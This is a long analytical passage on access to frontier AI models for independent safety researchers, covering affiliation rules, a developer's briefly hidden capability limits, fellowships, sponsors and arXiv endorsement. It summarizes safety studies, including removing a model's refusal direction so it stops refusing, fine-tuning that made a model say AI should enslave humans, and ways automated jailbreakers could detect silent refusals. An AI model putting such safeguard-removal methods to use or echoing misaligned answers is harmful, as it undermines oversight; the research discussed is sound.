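The best argument for affiliation rules is that they give developers some leverage over what people do after they get access. The worked example sorts applicants into honest and malicious, but some real applicants are in between, and might be tempted to sell a login or misuse the model out of curiosity. An employee who does so risks a salary, a reputation and perhaps a visa. A solo researcher on a six-month grant risks the grant and a good name in a small field. Those can matter a lot to the researcher, but a developer can't see them or use them to enforce its rules.

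Employers also keep records that can help in an investigation. After the anthrax letters, investigators could compare when particular scientists had been in the laboratory with when the letters were mailed. A researcher working alone at home has no entry log. Developers who expect to investigate misuse after the fact therefore have a reason to prefer people whose work is recorded by someone else, even if affiliated people are no more virtuous.

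However, the people most able to cause harm are also the most able to get an affiliation. A criminal group can found a security company, and an intelligence service can recruit someone who already works at one. Suppose that in the worked example each of the three affiliated malicious applicants could do ten times as much damage as each of the seven unaffiliated ones. The affiliation rule would then prevent about 19% of the possible harm and turn away 30% of the honest applicants.

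Affiliation also becomes a weaker proxy for trustworthiness the more heavily developers rely on it. If they give their most permissive models only to organizations, a larger share of malicious applicants should acquire an affiliation. Most honest independent researchers can't do the same, because they lack an employer for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as a contract that ended or a field with few jobs.

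How fast affiliation weakens as a proxy for trustworthiness depends on what the developer requires. A university email address can cost a few dollars. Anthropic's conditions for small security firms, such as a year of registration, are much better evidence because meeting them would take an attacker substantial money and patience. But an attacker with money and a year to spare can still meet them, and a lone alignment researcher living on a grant can't.

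## What exclusion costs safety research

Turning away an honest researcher harms the field only if that person would have done useful work with the access. Four well-known results from 2023 to 2025 give an idea of what independent researchers and very small groups can do. All four teams used models that anyone could download or pay for.

### Four results from independents and small groups

In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered that certain strings of text made OpenAI's models behave bizarrely. Their forum post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, credited only the MATS training program. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the tokens of open-weight models by the lists of numbers that represent them and noticed odd strings near the center, including the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp. When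 asked to repeat these strings, OpenAI's closed GPT-3 models dodged the request, insulted the user or produced a different word, such as "distribute". The strings had probably entered the models' vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins needed open-weight models to find the strings and ordinary access to GPT-3 to test them.

Later that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) helped to start a major line of interpretability research. The team was affiliated with EleutherAI, an open research group that grew out of an online chat server, as well as MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, which was only months old. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as a mix of a few features from a long list. The team trained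 theirs on open-weight models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which were tiny even then. On average, the features were easier to explain than those from older methods. The team needed only standard access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write and score the explanations. Anthropic published similar results within a month, so the field would have had the method without this paper, but not a second team's confirmation of it.

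In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) explained how chat models refuse harmful requests. Andy Arditi, the first author, gave his affiliation as "Independent", while his co-authors included people at ETH Zurich, the University of Maryland, MIT and Anthropic. The team compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and treated the difference as a direction inside the model. Removing that direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The experiments, which required changing the models' internals, covered 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters.

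The fourth result did need a closed developer's interface. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The team came mainly from Truthful AI, a small nonprofit, and several universities and institutes, and one author, Nathan Labenz, was independent. On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The same training on an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, produced such answers only about 5% of the time. But within months, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used different training data to produce the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters.

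The best evidence that today's affiliation rules do little harm to safety research is that they would not have stopped any of this work. But that evidence is skewed, because a project that fails for lack of access rarely leads to a paper. Some of the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed had dropped projects for that reason. Three of the four teams also included someone with an employer who might have applied for access for the group.

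The kinds of access on offer have also changed. Anthropic's own API doesn't offer fine-tuning, so a researcher couldn't use it to repeat the GPT-4o experiment on the company's strongest model.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic restricted help with AI research. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 with extra filters for general use. The launch announcement listed three subjects that would trigger the filters: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic said it would have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those requests and would tell users whenever this happened.

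A fourth limit appeared only in the system card, the long document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found it on page 13. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post from the day after the launch, reproduces the original wording. Anthropic would make Fable less effective at developing frontier language models, for example at building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), spreading training across many chips, or designing the chips. Fable would still appear to help, with no visible sign that Anthropic had modified the prompt, steered the model's activations or swapped in slightly retrained parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

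Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that filters would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic gave less explanation for the secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests the reason is that automated jailbreaking methods make thousands of attempts and learn from each refusal, while a slightly worse answer gives them much less to learn from. A commenter doubted this would stop a serious attacker, who could first collect a few hundred answers to obviously forbidden questions and then treat any answer of similar quality as a refusal.

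Anthropic's policy drew criticism within hours, Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the claim that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

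Much safety research, such as interpretability or training models to be safer, is close to frontier model development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports conversations with many of the writer's friends in the field, almost none of whom could tell whether their projects would trigger the hidden limits. They were therefore extremely reluctant to use Fable at all. Researchers can lose time to a hidden limit even if it never affects their work, because they can't rule it out.

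Late on June 10, Anthropic apologized and announced that it would make the limits visible. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated June 11, describes the new arrangement. In Anthropic's apps, requests about frontier model development now go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, though developers can choose to have another model answer instead. Someone who sends a model thousands of automated prompts can now see which answers are missing, whereas deliberately weakened answers would have corrupted the data without anyone noticing.

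Visible limits brought more false alarms, as Anthropic warned at the time in a statement Goldman quotes. One commenter on the forum post reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of early Fable sessions involved no switch, but that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about training a model.

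Disagreement continued over whether the limits should exist. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the fact that the limits were now visible but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong forum review of the system card, argued that Anthropic has legitimate reasons, including commercial ones, not to help others build frontier models, and that its serious mistake was hiding the limits.

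Two days after the reversal, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity filter that flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

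### What safety researchers ran into

Most reports of blocked safety work come from comments on *Model access for third-parties*, and they conflict. One researcher found Fable unusable for anything that involved pretraining, even with toy models, and thought unusual model designs also triggered the filter. Another had run about two million tokens of interpretability work on a custom model design and several small open-weight models without being blocked. When they compared details, the most likely explanation was that the first researcher had switched from Opus to Fable partway through a long conversation, and something earlier in it had triggered the filter.

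The first researcher had also given up quickly, fearing that Fable would sabotage even the prompts it accepted. In that case, the distrust caused by the hidden limits did more damage than the prompts they blocked.

Users also couldn't always tell which filter had stopped them. A commenter who asked about a paper's claim that the human brain is "undertrained" by the standards of AI models was immediately switched to Opus. Someone else tried to reproduce this and triggered a filter only when Fable began to write about spiking neural networks, which imitate biological neurons. The same material went through in the API. The biology filter may have caused both blocks.

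People at established safety groups reported problems too. The researcher who had called cybersecurity filters a huge issue for AI control work understood that Fable's safeguards caused refusals across a wider range of that work. A METR employee said that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure how well AI can do AI research. Apollo had no exemption. These groups are legal entities with staff and reputations, so a lack of affiliation can't explain their difficulties. In this episode, the restrictions applied to everyone outside Anthropic, including researchers with affiliations.

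The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a related problem, in which independent benchmark tests of Fable 5 triggered its safeguards. Testing with the filters on measures what customers get, but the scores can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters. Turning the filters off means testing a model the public can't use. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced a newer version in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scores 55.8%. Researchers without special access can reproduce only the Fable score.

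### Whether anyone can get an exemption

As of December 2026, no published program lifts the limits on AI development for safety researchers, whether or not they have an affiliation. Anthropic still restricts a narrow set of such tasks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, including distributed training and chip design. It has also extended this kind of filter to its cheaper Opus models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists frontier model development among the subjects that trigger the filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Those filters check everything the model reads, including uploaded files and search results, so a researcher could presumably trigger one by attaching a technical paper.

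An alignment researcher who wants help with a pretraining experiment has no exemption program to apply to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as a version with looser safeguards in the life sciences and, soon afterward, in cybersecurity. The life sciences program leaves all other safeguards in place. Anthropic described the two programs as open to vetted individuals and organizations, though at launch only a set of US organizations had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it is beginning to factor "account trust signals" into its filters, which might eventually help a long-standing customer with a clean record and no employer.

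The deepest exception went to METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The access is for judging the risks of Anthropic's models and practices, not for speeding up METR's own research.

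In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argued that Anthropic should have had a program from the start to give the wider research community access without the safeguards. He thought the only valid objection was the company's wish to control frontier AI, which he treated as a matter of knowing who the customer is. He named academics and nonprofit workers as obvious candidates. His list was open-ended, but a company that took it literally would again exclude researchers working alone on grants.

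### The argument for model access parity

*Model access for third-parties* uses "model access parity" to mean a small gap between the models available to developers' staff and those available to outsiders. Outsiders here include safety researchers, auditors, grantmakers and academic labs, but not the general public or rival developers. The paper called for the safety community to make parity a top priority for the following 6 to 12 months, partly because outsiders were still close to parity and any precedent might be hard to reverse.

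The disadvantage to excluded researchers depends on how much AI speeds up research and how fast that speedup grows. Let U(t) be the factor by which the best model at time t speeds up work. If outsiders' models are d months behind, insiders work faster by a factor of U(t)/U(t − d). If U grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, this ratio stays constant, so a three-month lag leaves outsiders at the same relative disadvantage in 2029 as in 2026. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the same lag puts them at a greater disadvantage each year.

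The author illustrated this with figures for software research from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. The ratios below follow from those figures.

| Date | Speed-up for insiders | Speed-up with a 3-month lag | Insiders' lead | Speed-up with a 6-month lag | Insiders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | about 2x | 1.4 times | about 1.5x | 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 9 times | 3.3x | 25 times |
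| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 20 times | 9x | 190 times |

With numbers like these, equal access could help outside organizations more than having ten times as many staff, as the author suggests. But the author marked the lagged figures for 2028 as uncertain and expects the table to overstate the gap, because AI speeds up work on most outsiders' subjects less than it speeds up software work. The conclusion depends even more on whether progress will accelerate this way at all. If it doesn't, the first row is the better guide, and a lag of a few months would slow outsiders somewhat but not make their work pointless.

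The post gives five possible causes of a gap, in decreasing order of expected severity:

- **Non-release:** the developer never sells its best models, or sells them only to a few partners.
- **Deployment lag:** outsiders get the models months after staff do. The author expects this to grow, partly because models will need more vetting.
- **Safeguards:** filters block outsiders' requests but probably not those of staff.
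- **Cost and rate limits:** outsiders can't afford, or aren't allowed, as much use as staff.
- **Elicitation techniques:** staff can fine-tune a model for their own tasks and outsiders can't.

The author worried little about cost, because philanthropists could probably pay if developers charged outsiders no markup, and could invest in computing companies now as a hedge against rising prices. That may be true for large organizations with committed funders, but someone with a $42,000 grant and no way to renew it early would feel a price rise immediately.

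A commenter argued that most good safety work will probably happen outside the leading company when it matters most, because most safety staff at the big developers will work for companies that aren't in the lead. Even the leader may restrict its best models to a shrinking group of its own employees. The commenter expected developers to build safer fine-tuning tools anyway, to protect against their own insiders, which would make it easier to let outsiders use them. Developers could probably give access to about one outsider for every five employees who have it without much extra risk.

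### Three replies

The post acknowledges that three to five organizations might account for most of the value of parity. That is plausible for auditing a developer, which takes a team, secure premises and a negotiated contract. But this arrangement also lets the developer choose its auditors. NDTV reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. METR, in the highest tier, can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

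The reply is much weaker for research that starts from an unexpected observation. Nobody drawing up a list of five organizations in 2022 would have included Rumbelow and Watkins. Developers also don't necessarily choose by research merit. *Model access for third-parties* had expected good security to get an outside group access to the strongest models, but Anthropic chose the first Mythos partners because they ran critical software, so an alignment nonprofit with perfect security would not have been chosen.

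A second reply is that independents can use open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these trail closed models by only about four months. Two of the four results above came from experiments on open-weight models, and a stronger model would have added little to them. A downloaded model also has no outside filter that the developer can adjust, so a researcher can use it for help with pretraining code without worrying about blocks or hidden interference.

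However, the four-month lag is measured against the closed models on sale. If those are themselves three to six months behind the best internal models, open-weight models are seven to ten months behind what the developers' own staff use. The largest open-weight models are also expensive to run. And a finding about one model may not carry over to another, as the difference between GPT-4o and Qwen in the emergent misalignment experiment showed, so researchers who want to know whether Fable deceives its users have to test Fable itself.

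The third reply is that anyone in a supported country can buy standard access. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An experiment with 10,000 prompts, each with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, would cost $600, or about 1.4% of the average Long-Term Future Fund grant. When the filters block a request, the researcher usually still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. The head of product management for Anthropic's research told Goldman that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8, so in those cases the researcher loses only that margin.

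Paid API access has also become slightly more limited. Since September 1, 2026, new API accounts can't edit Fable 5.1's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the record of its thinking. Anthropic made the change to stop a common distillation technique, but the change probably also rules out some experiments in which researchers alter what a model has written and observe how it continues. Existing accounts keep the ability until future model releases.

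### Research that the replies leave uncovered

| Kind of research | Open-weight models | Paid access to closed models | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting or altering a model's internals | Enough to develop methods | No access to internals | Whether the methods work on the strongest models |
| Measuring ordinary behavior, such as lying or flattery | Results may differ between models | Enough | Small |
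| Measuring how much a closed model could help a criminal | Only a rough guide | Filters stop most attempts | Large, and widest for individuals |
| Training experiments that need the best AI assistance | A few months behind | A weaker model answers some requests | Moderate, for nearly all outsiders |
| Testing a model before its release | No help | No help | Complete, except for chosen partners |

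Affiliation matters most for the stronger cybersecurity tiers (third row), because only organizations can apply for them. Dropping that rule would open the work to more people, but a mistaken approval could also do the most harm there.

In the last two rows, most organizations are as badly off as individuals, so changing the affiliation rules would achieve little by itself. That could change if Anthropic exempts safety research from its limits on AI development. If organizations became eligible first and individuals months later, as with Mythos, Apollo would benefit well before someone on a six-month grant, whose funding could run out in the meantime.

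## Hosts, fellowships and personal endorsement

Researchers without an employer can sometimes get access if a fellowship program, a host organization or one well-placed person vouches for them. The developer relies on that judgment instead of vetting the researcher itself. Some of those who vouch have worked with the researcher for months, while others have only read one application form.

### Fellowships

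A fellowship pays someone to do research for a few months under an experienced mentor. Anthropic and OpenAI both run fellowships for safety research. MATS places its fellows with mentors from several developers, government institutes and nonprofits.

Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its Fellows Program since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it over four months. Applicants don't need a PhD, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers, but Anthropic told applicants for the May and July 2026 cohorts that they would have to pass a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. A reviewer deciding on $1,000 of free credits can't spend that much time on each applicant.

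OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It prioritizes research ability over credentials but requires references.

| Program | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | Work permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 cohorts | 4 months, possibly longer | $3,850 a week in the US | About $15,000 a month | Fellows must already have the right to work in the US, UK or Canada, and must live there during the program |
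| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Monthly, amount not announced | API credits and other support | Remote work allowed |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total | All nationalities eligible |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | About 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | Support with a J-1, the US exchange visa |
| MATS extension, from autumn 2026 | 6 to 12 months | $7,680 a month | $8,000 a month | Not listed separately |

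The summer figures come from the forum announcement *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and the autumn figures from *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. About half of MATS fellows come from abroad. But Anthropic did not sponsor visas for its 2026 fellows, so a researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo without a permit for one of the three countries could not take part, even remotely.

It is hard to say how selective these programs are. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes an acceptance rate. According to Longterm Wiki, MATS had 461 applicants and a 15% acceptance rate for the training phase of summer 2023. MATS has since grown from 60 fellows in that cohort to 120 in its *Summer 2026* program, but interest in the field has presumably grown too, so the 2023 rate is a poor guide to the current one.

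#### What fellows can use

An Anthropic fellow's computing budget comes to about $60,000 over four months, or 60 times the usual award from the company's External Researcher Access Program. But Anthropic told applicants that fellows would mainly use open-weight models and public APIs, and OpenAI's fellows get no access to its internal systems. A fellowship provides funding and a mentor, but it doesn't automatically give access to unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards.

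Anthropic's list of fellows' projects includes an open-source method for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Another project found that a model can pass a trait, such as a fondness for owls, to a second model through number sequences unrelated to owls. Fellows working on security built agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts, along with two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since tightened its cybersecurity filters, which would now probably interrupt that kind of work, though a fellow could ask a mentor inside the company for help.

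#### What happens afterward

Many fellows stop needing outside access because they get a job. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full time, and the company says it has helped many more into safety work elsewhere. Neither company promises anything to fellows who leave without a job. Once their budget runs out, they have a publication and some useful contacts, but the same access as any other customer.

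Over 80% of MATS fellows get an extension, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. At 2026 rates, a six-month extension is worth about $94,000 in stipend and computing, more than twice the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. MATS decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work done in the first 12 weeks, according to the forum post *Applying to MATS*. The blind review is a useful check on the mentor, who has seen far more of the fellow's work than anyone else but may also have become a friend.

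MATS fellows may still formally count as independent researchers. For an earlier cohort, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* told participants to treat their stipends as private grants to individuals for independent research. The money came from AI Safety Support, a separate nonprofit, so MATS neither employed nor funded them. A fellow in that position applying for OpenAI's free credits could name MATS as a "research organization", but OpenAI doesn't say whether it would accept that. If it did, the fellow would lose the credits when they left MATS.

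One nonprofit, Constellation, supports several of these programs. It handled applications and interviews for Anthropic's 2026 fellows and runs their workspace in Berkeley. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* also reports that OpenAI's fellows can work there. Constellation's own *Astra Fellowship* offers $8,400 a month, about $15,000 a month in computing for empirical researchers, and help with visas. Constellation's role in several programs probably improves vetting, since it sees many candidates and can compare them. But an applicant who makes a poor impression on Constellation may have fewer places left to try.

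### Hosts and fiscal sponsors

Supervision is the one job an organization does for a developer that a person working alone can't do. A host organization could supervise independent researchers if it held the account. Anthropic's free credit program has a simple version of this. According to Anthropic, a research program with a shared account can add and remove people and monitor what everyone uses. A fellowship or shared office that did this for independent researchers could notice misuse and cut off the person responsible.

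Giving a researcher a desk in a shared office doesn't by itself let the host monitor their use of a model. Constellation says its Berkeley center has more than 300 visitors a week, and a visitor who uses a personal account is no easier for Constellation to monitor than someone working at home. Hosts also can't always extend their own approval to guests. Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access, for example, forbid it.

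Fiscal sponsors are better placed to sign contracts. How much they can do depends on the type of sponsorship, and two types are common in the United States:

- **The sponsor takes in the whole project.** The researchers become its employees or contractors, and the project is legally part of the sponsor. The sponsor can sign a developer's terms, require a managed laptop and dismiss someone who breaks the rules.
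- **The sponsor only passes on grants.** It checks that the researcher spends the money on the agreed charitable purpose, and the researcher remains legally separate. The sponsor has about as much control over the researcher's use of a model as any other funder, which is very little.

An "organization" field on an application form doesn't distinguish between a host, a fellowship and a personal endorsement. To tell them apart, a developer would have to ask who employs the applicant and who can see the account.

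Even a sponsor that employs its researchers has good reason not to sign for the more sensitive programs. Signing OpenAI's cybersecurity terms, for example, would expose it to claims without the usual cap. Sponsors typically earn a percentage of the grants they manage. A 10% fee on a $42,000 grant would bring in $4,200, and most boards would refuse to risk the money of every other project they oversee for that amount. Sponsors have little reason to object to signing for free credits, because the terms are much milder and the worst likely outcome is a closed account.

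### Institutes for unaffiliated scholars

Some institutes give an affiliation to scholars who don't have one. The best known was the Ronin Institute, a New Jersey nonprofit incorporated in 2012. It dissolved in September 2024, and its email, Slack and website shut down. In April 2025, former members incorporated a replacement in California, the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0). It is a separate legal entity, and members of the old institute had to apply to join.

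RIIS 2.0 charges its members, called Fellows, $100 a year, with a possible discount for people in low- and middle-income countries. Applicants must be adults with the equivalent of at least a year of university study and must intend to pursue scholarship. Nobody can join if a similar institute has turned them down or expelled them over proven misconduct. Applicants also have to attend an event and meet existing Fellows. At least two volunteers review each application, which takes around 60 days.

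In return, Fellows can put the institute's name on papers and proposals, and they get an email inbox at its domain and an entry in its public directory. RIIS 2.0 has an identifier in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research bodies. A reviewer who spends only a few seconds checking an applicant's affiliation would see no problem with it.

RIIS 2.0, a community run by volunteers, disclaims almost everything a developer might want from an organization. It does not fund, supervise, review or approve its Fellows' research, and it has no ethics board. It does not currently accept grants on members' behalf as a routine service, and says it still lacks the legal and administrative setup to act reliably as a fiscal sponsor or institutional applicant. These limits rule out any access program that requires the organization itself to sign.

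OpenAI and Google don't say whether they accept institutes like RIIS 2.0 for research credits. OpenAI's phrase "other research organization" is broad enough to cover it, and Google's "academic research organization" might be. Fellows are neither faculty nor postdocs, so they aren't eligible for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. An ordinary Fellow also can't sign for the institute in OpenAI's biology program.

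If OpenAI accepts RIIS 2.0 affiliation for credits, a solo researcher could pay $100 for a chance at $1,000 in credits. The wait could reach about six months: two for RIIS 2.0, up to three for OpenAI's next quarterly review, and four to six weeks for the credits. OpenAI would learn only that a couple of volunteers found the person's scholarly intentions credible.

The Ronin case also shows a weakness in checks that rely on an email domain. Saydjari (2025), in *Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0) By-laws Group Progress Update*, reported that the old institute's web domain passed to the new organization on April 24, 2025, the day after its incorporation. An address at ronininstitute.org now comes from a different legal entity with different members and rules, and software that checks only the domain can't detect the change.

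A researcher can belong to several such bodies. RIIS 2.0 mentions IGDORE, the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education, as another affiliation its scholars may hold. The National Coalition of Independent Scholars (NCIS) is more of an association than a host. Its *Membership Levels & Qualifications* lists fees for partner groups of $45 to $145, depending on size. A second or third membership makes a CV look fuller, but none of these bodies can monitor what a member does with a model.

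### Sponsorship by a developer's employee

Anthropic offers one form of special treatment that depends on a working relationship with an employee instead of an organizational affiliation. Researchers who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can tell that employee they need an exemption from the usage policy. The employee can then start an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic labels the researcher's account accordingly.

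The exemption matters for people who study jailbreaking, because their work looks like abuse. Anthropic's enforcement staff act when the share of rule-breaking prompts reaches a certain level, and a researcher who tests a thousand attacks will reach it quickly. Anthropic doesn't say whether the exemption also loosens the automatic filters that block answers.

No published rule requires the researcher to have an employer. A solo grantee who writes papers with someone at Anthropic could qualify, but a ten-person nonprofit with no such contact could not. Anthropic also doesn't publish what the endorsing employee must show, how long approval takes or when it expires. The employee presumably vouches for the researcher's intentions and the project's value, and would have to explain any misuse of the account.

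A personal tie can lead to much deeper access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how seven developers supported outside safety research. Under deep access to models, the only item it listed for Anthropic was the employee-level access that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had recently received. For the other six, it listed things that anyone could use, such as downloadable models or OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Greenblatt's case shows that Anthropic has been willing to make an arrangement for a particular person, but he works for an established safety organization, so it doesn't show that an independent researcher could get the same access.

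A researcher's chance of meeting a suitable employee depends on the company. In the same comparison, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each supplied many MATS mentors, while OpenAI supplied one. The Future of Life Institute found no mentoring or funding for outside safety researchers at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI has since started its own fellowship, which should help.

### Endorsement at arXiv

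arXiv has used personal endorsement for years, on a far larger scale than any access program. The rule of January 21, 2026, under which a university address alone no longer gets a newcomer through, exempts people who have already posted in the same section, as Jones (2026), who reported the change for *Science*, notes.

arXiv's Ralph Wijers explained the problem with fraudulent papers in more detail in that article, which Zhang (2026) translated into Chinese. For years, moderators rejected about 4% of submissions. From early 2025 the number of worthless papers written by AI grew rapidly, starting in computer science, and the rejection rate rose to an estimated 10% to 12%. At the roughly 20,000 submissions a month that the article gives, that means 2,000 or more rejections instead of 800. Almost all of the AI-written junk came from first-time submitters, Wijers said, many of them very junior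 people who perhaps wanted a publication for a job or graduate school application. He also expected language models to improve until moderators could no longer recognize fake papers by reading them, which is an argument for checking the author instead.

#### What an endorser does

arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, and to check that it suits the subject area, but not to verify the results. One positive endorsement is enough for a field. arXiv can withdraw it if the author breaks the rules, according to *Math Endorsement*, and can also stop someone from endorsing others. These are mild penalties, and some endorsers set themselves a higher standard. Monperrus publishes a three-step protocol for deciding whom to endorse. It begins with a request for a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification, because requests can come from fake accounts and bots. An independent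 researcher can pass that step as easily as a professor.

#### The effect on unaffiliated authors

arXiv's January rule changed less than it seems for authors without an institution, who generally needed an endorser already. Newcomers at universities now have to find one too, which makes the rule fairer in that respect. But a graduate student can ask a supervisor, while a solo researcher may have to write to strangers whose papers they have cited. arXiv tells authors not to email large numbers of possible endorsers, and some independent researchers post public appeals on forums instead.

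The *Open Letter* (2026) describes an independent researcher's formal complaint to arXiv in January that its endorsement system puts people without academic connections at a structural disadvantage. The complaint proposed a provisional route in which arXiv's own staff could review a first paper. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account of a single case. The proposal is sensible, but it would add reviewing work for moderators who already struggle with the volume.

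Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told *Science* that arXiv's approach was reasonable, but he worried that the same rule at smaller and newer servers could exclude legitimate researchers without strong academic ties. Those researchers lost another option in August 2025, when the general preprint service his center hosts stopped taking new papers because most submissions were of poor quality. These restrictions also affect access to models, because a preprint is among the few things a researcher without an employer can show to a program that judges applicants by their work.

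#### What endorsement didn't stop

In September 2026, arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as in September 2024. They generated nearly 9,000 support tickets (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Repositories are getting sharply more papers per author, partly because AI tools speed up some research tasks. On October 1, arXiv therefore introduced a temporary limit on how often anyone can submit, in every subject, while it works out better rules.

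Submissions might have grown even faster without endorsement, so the record doesn't prove that the rule failed. But endorsement applies when a person enters a field and doesn't limit how much they submit later. A developer that admitted researchers on a colleague's word would also be checking them only at entry, so it would still need to monitor accounts after approval.

### What the person vouching knows and risks

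| Who vouches | What they look at | What they could lose | What follows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a developer's fellowship | References, interviews, then months of work | Time, and some of the program's reputation | Stipend, computing, a mentor | With the fellowship, unless the company hires the fellow |
| MATS mentor and blind reviewers | 12 weeks of research | The mentor's credibility with MATS | Up to a year of further funding | With the extension |
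| Fiscal sponsor | Budget and purpose of the project | Its charitable standing, and money if it signs a developer's terms | A legal entity that can sign | With the grant or the sponsorship agreement |
| RIIS 2.0 | Education, intentions, past misconduct | The institute's good name | An affiliation and an email address | After 12 months without renewal |
| Anthropic employee | Whatever they have seen while collaborating | Standing with colleagues | Exemption from the usage policy, if approved | Not stated |
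| arXiv endorser | The author or the paper | The right to endorse | Permission to submit in one field | Only if arXiv withdraws it |

Mentors and collaborators see how a researcher behaves, which a form can't show. After 12 weeks, a MATS mentor has seen whether a fellow admits mistakes, follows instructions about sensitive results and does the research they said they would do. This is better evidence of competence than a university post, and probably better evidence of intent too, although a patient attacker could behave well for three months. In the table, the people who know the researcher best have the least formal responsibility, while the sponsor that signs a contract may never have watched the researcher work.

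Personal endorsement can also be fast. An arXiv endorser approves someone by entering a code, and an employee who already knows the project doesn't have to investigate it. Fellowships are much slower. Applications for OpenAI's fellowship closed on May 3, OpenAI promised decisions by July 25, and the program began on September 14. Someone whose six-month grant began at the deadline would have had less than two months left when the program started.

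#### Dependence on the developer

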